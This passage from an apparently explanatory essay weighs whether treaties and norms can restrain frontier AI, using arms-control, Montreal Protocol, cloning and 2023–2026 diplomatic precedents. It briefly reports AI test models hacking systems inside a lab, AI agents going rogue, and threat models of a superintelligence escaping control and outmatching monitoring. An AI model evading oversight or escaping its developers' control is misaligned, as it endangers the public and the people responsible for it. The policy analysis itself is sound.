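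Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the exact dates matter little. But the underlying problem is plausible, and a treaty could reduce it by limiting the supply of new chips as well as training.

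Verification is mainly a problem once an agreement exists, but doubts about it can also turn people against a treaty beforehand, as in the American experiment on the nuclear ban treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even very soon, but only with substantial political will. Most of the methods it describes first need years of research. Governments may therefore have to want restraint enough to fund verification before they can trust one another to comply.

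### The danger to the country that builds it

One difference between AI and ordinary weapons favours restraint. A weapon that works as intended harms the enemy, but a superintelligent system that escaped control would also harm the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason not to build one, less to gain from cheating on an agreement, and a strong reason to stop others from building one. Baker and colleagues note that extreme shared risks have led rivals to cooperate before, for example after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

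Some weapons share this feature to a lesser degree. At Loos in 1915, the wind blew British gas back over British troops, and a contagious disease released in war could spread to the attacker's own population. These dangers may have made gas and germs easier to give up, but both also had limited military value, so it is hard to know how much the dangers mattered.

The threat to the developer should help both a norm and an agreement, but only among governments that take the threat seriously enough, as in the payoff model of an AI race. Even a leader who believed uncontrolled AI would be disastrous might trust his own engineers to keep their system under control.

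### Is nuclear power a better comparison?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, at least for civilian AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly even when AI models improve quickly. They also think most risks come from how people deploy AI, so a country that allowed careless deployment would mainly hurt itself. For accidents, they therefore prefer the comparison with nuclear power, which never led to an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

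Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

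Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and falling costs make such limits harder to enforce. If everyone relied on the same few models, a flaw in one could also affect a huge number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences against misuse and accidents, such as better cybersecurity.

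The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the group behind AI 2027, a scenario about the rapid development of superintelligence. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, inside the companies that build it. If so, slow adoption by hospitals or banks would matter little, because AI companies use their own latest models almost immediately. The group thinks audits and monitoring can help control AI systems whose abilities are close to human. But it compares using such methods against a superintelligence to using ordinary internet security against a national spy agency.

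The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea of a separate category of speculative risks. Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war too, but governments still prepare for it. In early March 2020, some people thought a global coronavirus pandemic was unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions, even though cases were growing exponentially.

The main disagreement is about where the danger arises. A treaty limiting development would restrict the wrong thing if the danger arises when people deploy AI, but rules on deployment would come too late if it arises inside a laboratory. The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's test models is some evidence that the danger arises inside a laboratory, since OpenAI had not deployed them. But the hack fell far short of a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that such a system could escape human control altogether.

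Nuclear power also shows that a useful commercial technology can lose public support without a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it provoked a strong backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely limited its use. Italian voters, for example, backed limits on nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. An AI accident might change preferences in the same way, although nuclear power was easier to give up because people could get electricity from other sources.

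### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In one respect it is a closer precedent for AI than the weapons treaties, because these chemicals were profitable civilian products.

Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Many Americans soon stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985. The warning had changed what some consumers and one powerful government wanted before there was a treaty or the most dramatic evidence. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, but aerosols were easy to give up because shoppers could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants.

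Substitutes mattered even more for the later cuts. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when they were expected to create a market for substitutes. The United States also had little reason to cheat. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would greatly exceed the costs even if the country acted alone.

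Gan counts the Montreal Protocol among agreements whose parties could check compliance, and cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when joining and complying are in each country's interest. The protocol helped create that interest by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for phasing out CFCs. So far, frontier AI has no substitute that is safer and equally profitable. Narrow AI tools or existing models could become one if they satisfied most customers.

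### Cloned and gene-edited babies

The birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, became public in February 1997. Polls soon found that a large majority of Americans opposed cloning people. Governments later tried to negotiate a United Nations treaty against it but could not agree on whether to ban cloning for medical research too. In 2005, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a baby, even though the United States still has no federal law against it.

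Public opposition to cloning came before the declaration, so the declaration can't have caused it. There was also little demand for cloning. Scientists had made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, many cloned animals had serious defects, and most couples who wanted a child had other options. No government feared that falling behind in cloning would weaken its military or its exports.

Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit, is a harder test because it could prevent disease. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said it was appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Later that year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and China later made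 implanting edited embryos a crime.

The reaction suggests that scientists shared a strong norm, although they objected mainly that the technique was not yet safe. Demand for editing is also lower because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid doing so by testing their embryos. The norm may face a harder test if editing becomes safer, as several American start-ups hope.

### Technologies that were delayed or abandoned

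The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many other cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, sometimes one that had seemed inevitable. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, for example, ended without a bomb. His reasons for some of the other cases show how seldom restraint came from a change in what people valued:

| Technology | Main reason for delay or abandonment | Did preferences change? |
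|---|---|---|
| Mechanised sawmills in England | People wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them | No |
| Early electric cars | Buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine | Yes, but not towards restraint |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | High costs and fear of accidents | Possibly |
| Soviet national computer network | A government committee cancelled it | No clear sign |
| French hovertrains | Conflicts of interest within the state elite | No clear sign |

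A rule can restrain people without changing what they want. Investors avoided sawmills for centuries because they thought the machines were illegal, although no such law existed. A treaty limiting AI training might similarly discourage investors long before anyone enforced it.

Treaties played a smaller part in ending some weapons programmes than it might appear. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather modification programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in 1972, five years before states signed a convention against such methods. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also abandoned radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

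Maas thinks people probably underestimate how often restraint happens, because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace in public memory. He finds a few cases in which concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure made a real difference. But projects were easier to abandon when they took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. They were also easier to abandon when a single institution controlled them or the public disliked the technology. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Several companies are developing it, and each can sell an improved model long before anyone reaches superintelligence. Campaigners have a better chance of changing public opinion of the technology than any of the other conditions.

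## Have AI agreements so far moved governments?

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, but since 2019 governments have signed or endorsed milder texts about AI. If writing down a norm changes what governments want, some of them should have changed position afterwards. Several did, but usually after an election or a frightening incident, and sometimes they moved away from what they had signed.

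### Which agreements limit frontier AI?

None of the main international texts on AI restricts how capable a model a company may build.

| Text | Legal force | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (2019) | Non-binding | General values such as transparency, safety and accountability |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Non-binding | To work together on the risks of frontier AI |
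| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on countries that ratify it | To protect human rights and democracy when authorities use AI |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Non-binding | Regular scientific reports and meetings |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Non-binding | Wider access to AI and voluntary safety measures |
| Carolina Principles (2026) | Non-binding | Light regulation and no new AI regulators |

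In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) calls the international response to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding". He thinks the main thing missing is red lines, especially against AI that nobody could control or contain. In 2024, the United Nations estimated that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred countries had joined none.

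The only treaty among the AI agreements so far is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European countries, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

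The convention mainly covers public authorities. Each country can choose how to deal with risks from private companies, and national defence is outside its scope. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A country could therefore ratify it and still let its companies train models of any size. The provision closest to a restriction requires countries to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

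In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military AI or can impose limits. They could still influence how dangerous governments believe AI to be. In the payoff model of a race to superintelligence, that belief determines whether a promise of restraint can work.

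The commitment closest to a limit came from companies. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 of them promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company set its own.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and other countries followed. It is unclear how much the summit changed what governments did, because two days before it began, President Biden had already ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

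The change didn't last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement, and both soon dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Chesterman recalls that many attendees found the summit more like a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it. Both countries had changed government since Bletchley. If officials had fully accepted a norm of caution, it would probably have outlasted an election, as the IMF's rule on payments partly did in countries that moved to the left.

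The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended a day late because governments disagreed on the text. Twelve countries that had refused to sign on the Friday returned after the drafters described the guidelines as voluntary and non-binding, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială a fost semnat* (2026). That wording also persuaded the United States, whose chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, argued that countries gain strategic autonomy by owning the technology, not by limiting it.

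Eventually, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration (Business Standard, *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026). They supported wider access to AI, a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy, and "industry-led voluntary measures". About three times as many signed as at Bletchley, but the new text dealt less with dangerous frontier models and was very shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth.

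Still, American officials held out over the wording of the non-binding declaration, which suggests they thought it could have some effect. They may have expected other governments or activists to quote it against them later, as in the spiral model of human rights.

Governments can also formally agree on a norm against restricting AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that the US would press G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The next day, every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles encourage governments to write separate rules for each industry, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider what they lose by delaying new products.

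The technology commissioner of the EU, which is also a G20 member, warned at the meeting about attacks by uncontrolled AI models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Two weeks after the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke there, the president of the European Commission called for slower frontier AI development. China has backed the texts from Bletchley, New Delhi and North Carolina, although they favor different approaches. These cases suggest that a government's signature on such a text is a poor guide to what it wants.

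### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have held formal discussions on autonomous weapons since 2014, much longer than on frontier AI. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a rule that all the others want.

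In 2012, before the talks began, the Pentagon required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American governments have since preferred national rules and voluntary guidelines to a treaty. In October 2026, the United States proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding text, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

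Russia has opposed binding law on autonomous weapons throughout. In November 2023, its representative objected that a General Assembly resolution on these weapons would undermine the talks under the weapons convention, where Russia has a veto. Three years later, at the convention's five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. It insisted that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other country supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

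China's position is less clear. In 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. It now favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, but has not said when that might be. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that the ambiguity is calculated.

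The UN's First Committee, in which all member states discuss disarmament, has voted on lethal autonomous weapons several times. The table compares the 2023 vote, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, with the vote of 29 October 2026.

| Country | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Belarus | Against | Against |
| Israel, North Korea | Abstained | Against |
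| United States | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained |
| India, Mali, Niger | Against | Did not vote against |
| **Total in favour** | **164** | **163** |

The total hardly changed, but the resolutions became stronger. In 2023, countries requested a report from the Secretary-General. In 2025, they called for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups. In 2026, they called for negotiations on rules. Most governments kept voting yes throughout, which suggests that support for regulating these weapons had deepened. But governments risk little by voting yes, because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

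US resistance seems to have hardened beyond the 2026 resolution, which the country may have opposed only because the text called for negotiations. In December 2025, the United States voted against a much milder resolution that arranged informal discussions of military AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 167 countries supported it. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution on military AI, when Biden was president. Its position changed after an election and moved away from codification.

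By the middle of the Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on one before the meeting. They could not get consensus, so early on 21 November the parties instead asked a group of government experts to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

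Press accounts differ on which countries resisted binding rules. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises a Guardian report, lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Ukrainian report also says China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled, while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

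Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Under the old mandate, the experts had drafted only the elements of a possible instrument. The new one goes slightly further, but after twelve years governments still haven't decided whether they are writing a law.

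### Has human control become a norm?

The idea that humans should control the use of force has spread much further than support for a treaty. In 2019, the convention's parties, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Before the Review Conference, the government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, according to the Turkish news site Anews. About three quarters of Americans favoured a ban on these weapons in 2025, so the American government's refusal of a treaty doesn't reflect public opposition.

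But governments have kept the norm vague. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the experts' draft. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, РБК-Україна reported. Without it, a commander could launch a swarm of drones, never see what they attack, and still claim to have kept human control.

Meanwhile, armies are preparing to use more autonomous systems. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans that month for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. That tolerance suggests the norm against such weapons isn't yet very strong.

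Observers also disagree about whether anyone has broken the norm. IBTimes UK cites experts who say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use, while Africanews cites activists who say some forces have already deployed drones that can strike targets independently. The norm against poison gas was easier to defend because soldiers could tell when they had been gassed, whereas a drone strike looks much the same whether or not a person chose the target.

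Governments that refused binding law have therefore kept refusing it, while the language of human control has spread. The language probably spread partly because each government could interpret it in its own way. An AI treaty that required "meaningful oversight" of training could similarly win wide support because each signatory could decide that its existing practices met the requirement.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

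In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already promised this in 2022, so its position didn't change. For China, it was a new public commitment, although there is no sign that Chinese leaders had ever wanted to let a machine make the decision.

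A vote a year later showed that governments can support a norm and still oppose codifying it. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France were among the nine, although they had jointly promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions. China did not vote against the resolution. The three may have objected to letting other countries set rules for their arsenals, or to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

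Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. At the time, Trump said he would leave American AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

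The dialogue fits the view that agreements work by changing expectations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release. A government can want all of this and still want to win the race. But over time, shared testing could give both sides the same evidence about how dangerous the models are, which could change how they rank the outcomes.

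On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to the broadcaster VOA, the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. It would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its exact terms are unknown outside the talks. It is unclear whether a single drone strike counts as "major", or whether Xi would describe the understanding the same way.

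Trump and Xi could have put their understanding on AI in writing. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they met Vladimir Putin the same day, and that all three then declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence was easy to agree on because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used it in 1985. New wording about AI would have taken longer to negotiate, so the lack of a text doesn't prove that either side was insincere. But it does make the understanding easier to drop, because critics have only a television interview to quote.

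American officials have already used the understanding in another negotiation. In Geneva that week, the US delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, while still resisting a binding treaty. The delegates may have felt they had to justify refusing the treaty, which Finnemore and Sikkink would take as evidence of a norm. They may also have hoped an informal understanding would make a treaty look unnecessary.

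### Has Trump changed his mind about AI?

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. This was new for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

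Events may explain the change better than any agreement does. KJZZ links the announcement to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also opposed unlimited data-centre construction in the midterm elections. The talks with Xi may also have contributed, since Trump rejected new guardrails after their September meeting and accepted the idea after their November one. Xi's willingness to accept guardrails may have convinced Trump that China would not exploit American ones, which would be a change in his expectations but not necessarily in his preferences.

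He still wanted to win. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said at the same press conference, according to Frudd, using his abbreviation for superintelligence. Bessent said that human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to stay at the frontier. That week, the US government also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both governments could accept an agreement on how armies use AI because it did not restrict the race to develop AI.

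### Which governments want to slow down?

In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, became one of the most powerful politicians to support slowing frontier AI development. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the leading AI companies thought it was time to "pace the frontier", and that if they were clear about this, politicians should be too. She also cited incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

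The phrase von der Leyen used had come from the industry, where employees had put it in their open letter two months earlier. Constructivists expect this of norm entrepreneurs in the first stage of a norm's life, and it happened without a treaty. But she announced no new limit. She promised to invite the companies to a meeting and to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying models (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026).

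A slowdown would also cost Europe less than it would cost the United States, because most of the companies von der Leyen wants to slow down are American. In the same speech, she said Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to benefit most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) points out that her message in 2025 was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". She may have become more worried about AI, or she may have concluded that Europe wouldn't win the race anyway. Either would make restraint more attractive, but only the first would be evidence that a norm had persuaded her.

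Trump responded to the same warnings with an accord that asked companies to police themselves. He and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. The pledge covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company could meet these conditions and keep training larger models as fast as before. The accord might help a norm of outside scrutiny spread among engineers, but no government gave anything up by supporting it.

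In June, the US government temporarily stopped the operation of two Anthropic models on national security grounds, according to InfoCom. No international agreement required it to do so. This suggests that American officials' willingness to restrict AI depends more on their own view of the danger than on the agreements they have signed.

Xi called in September for AI to remain "under human control", which is a different aim from slowing it down. Business Standard reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had recently accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. If Chinese leaders share that suspicion, an American proposal to slow down could make them less willing to accept limits.

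### Do governments sign only what costs them nothing?

Von Stein's selection effect applies to AI agreements too, except that some countries also rewrite the text before they agree to it. The United States accepted the New Delhi text once it was explicitly voluntary. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed on nuclear launch decisions, which neither wanted to give to a machine. The countries with the most to lose resisted texts that would have required a person to check each target or committed governments to negotiating a binding treaty.

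But governments don't always know in advance how much a commitment will constrain them. According to Chesterman's account of Maas's book, small groups of experts can define a new technology as a problem, agree on norms for it and later provide the basis for wider cooperation. Maas thinks a red line against AI in nuclear command may be gaining support in this way. The United States had to change little to keep the promise in 2022, when its nuclear systems already required human decisions. The promise would be more of a constraint if a faster automated system later offered a military advantage, and a president who wanted that system would have to explain breaking it.

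The strongest evidence that norms have moved governments comes from countries with less at stake. Over 160 of them went from requesting a report on autonomous weapons to requesting negotiations, and India, Mali and Niger stopped voting against these requests. Most of these countries don't make advanced autonomous weapons, so their joining a treaty would restrain few arsenals, but it could still isolate the countries that refuse. If the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty under the weapons convention, supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

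Chesterman is sceptical that governments will build strong institutions before a disaster. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. The smaller incidents of 2026 drew responses from Brussels and Washington, which is consistent with his view, but so far these consist of a planned meeting, a voluntary pledge and guardrails with no published content.

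The next test was due in December 2026, when G20 leaders were to meet at Trump's golf club near Miami and formally adopt the Carolina Principles. The United States had cut down the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for another meeting with Xi, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). Putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing would be a small step towards codification. It would be better evidence that the two governments' aims had changed if the text restored the duty to check AI-selected targets, because both armies would then have to give up some speed.

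## Can a treaty come before the leading states want restraint?

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, and neither government has accepted any. Both would have to want restraint before they signed, so campaigners who hope a treaty will create that desire face a circular problem.

The problem is sometimes less severe. A government can sign a treaty for other reasons, such as a trade concession, and the treaty might then change the minds of voters, engineers or a later president. In the Trust world of the payoff model, where each state would pause if it expected the other to, the two governments need only reassurance, which inspections could provide. The problem is most severe when one of them would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

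Advocates have proposed starting with the two leading powers, with a majority of other states, or with non-binding texts that harden over time.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement.

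*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes a 15-member council that would decide most questions by majority vote. The two-member council is less democratic, but it gives most power to the states whose consent is hardest to get.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

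| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than this into a monitored facility. Developers have already trained models with more computation than the ban would allow. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models.

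The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and would still face the same measures after leaving. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals. Such threats could make a reluctant country comply, but wouldn't change its view of restraint.

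Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, though they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of that.

### What the MIRI draft assumes

The draft treaty is meant for governments that already fear superintelligence, and its preamble describes the parties as "alarmed" that superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, but they expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, no country that understood the threat would reject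 a ban.

That page concedes that some leader might gamble if he saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it maintains that the evidence points to near-certain death. Scher and colleagues themselves write that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is much closer to that 5%. They think 10% should be enough to justify a halt, and perhaps it should, but a leader could accept that figure and still decide to race.

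The MIRI draft therefore assumes that much of the change in preferences constructivists would want a treaty to produce has already happened. MIRI's *Summary* answers that many policies lack political will until they suddenly have it. It suggests that a crisis, a surge of popular support or better understanding among policymakers could prompt rapid action. Each of these would come before governments adopted the treaty, and the text would then be ready for them to use.

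Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would first renounce certain uses of AI, including first strikes with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would next negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before adopting the full agreement. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path.

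If an agreement between the leading powers changed preferences, it would probably do so during these early steps. Officials who studied the same warning signs for years might come to agree about the danger, much as inexperienced Ukrainian officials came to accept European standards on citizenship. They might also discover that their rival was further behind than they had thought, and decide that they could win.

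### A bargain or a threat

The two powers could also reach an agreement without sharing MIRI's fears. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that both countries pace frontier development together. China would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and the United States would stop restricting China's access to chips. LawAI accepts that China might then catch up or take the lead, and thinks any deal would probably require parity.

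China could accept this bargain just to get the chips. The United States would have to value joint pacing more than its lead, so it would still need to want restraint before it agreed. It was still tightening its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen talks in November 2026.

A threat might get a leading state to accept limits on AI after bargaining has failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The United States accepts monitoring that applies mostly to itself, and China might receive older models or a share of the economic gains. American leaders would slow down because they feared war, not AI, so they would have little reason to continue if the threat faded.

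### A majority without the leading powers

Most countries could ban frontier AI development without waiting for the United States or China, just as 122 states adopted the nuclear ban treaty without the nuclear-armed states. The countries behind the ban would then rely on stigma to influence those that have frontier developers.

A treaty can stigmatize companies even in countries that reject it. The United States never joined the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, but many foreign banks and pension funds stopped investing in the companies that made them. In 2016, Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, said it would stop making them. But it had few orders left and the bombs were a small part of its business, so it could stop more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could give up frontier AI.

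*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that a coalition of middle powers adopt verification rules like MIRI's and use trade restrictions to push other countries, including the superpowers, to join. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two possible members, have leverage because Taiwan's TSMC makes most AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

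This plan avoids the original circularity because the superpowers don't have to consent at the start. But Taiwan relies on American arms, and the United States could threaten or reward the coalition's members one at a time until too few remained. Members would probably stay only if they feared superintelligence more than American retaliation. The plan therefore still depends on governments believing strongly in the danger, starting with those of countries like the Netherlands and Canada.

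### Non-binding texts that harden

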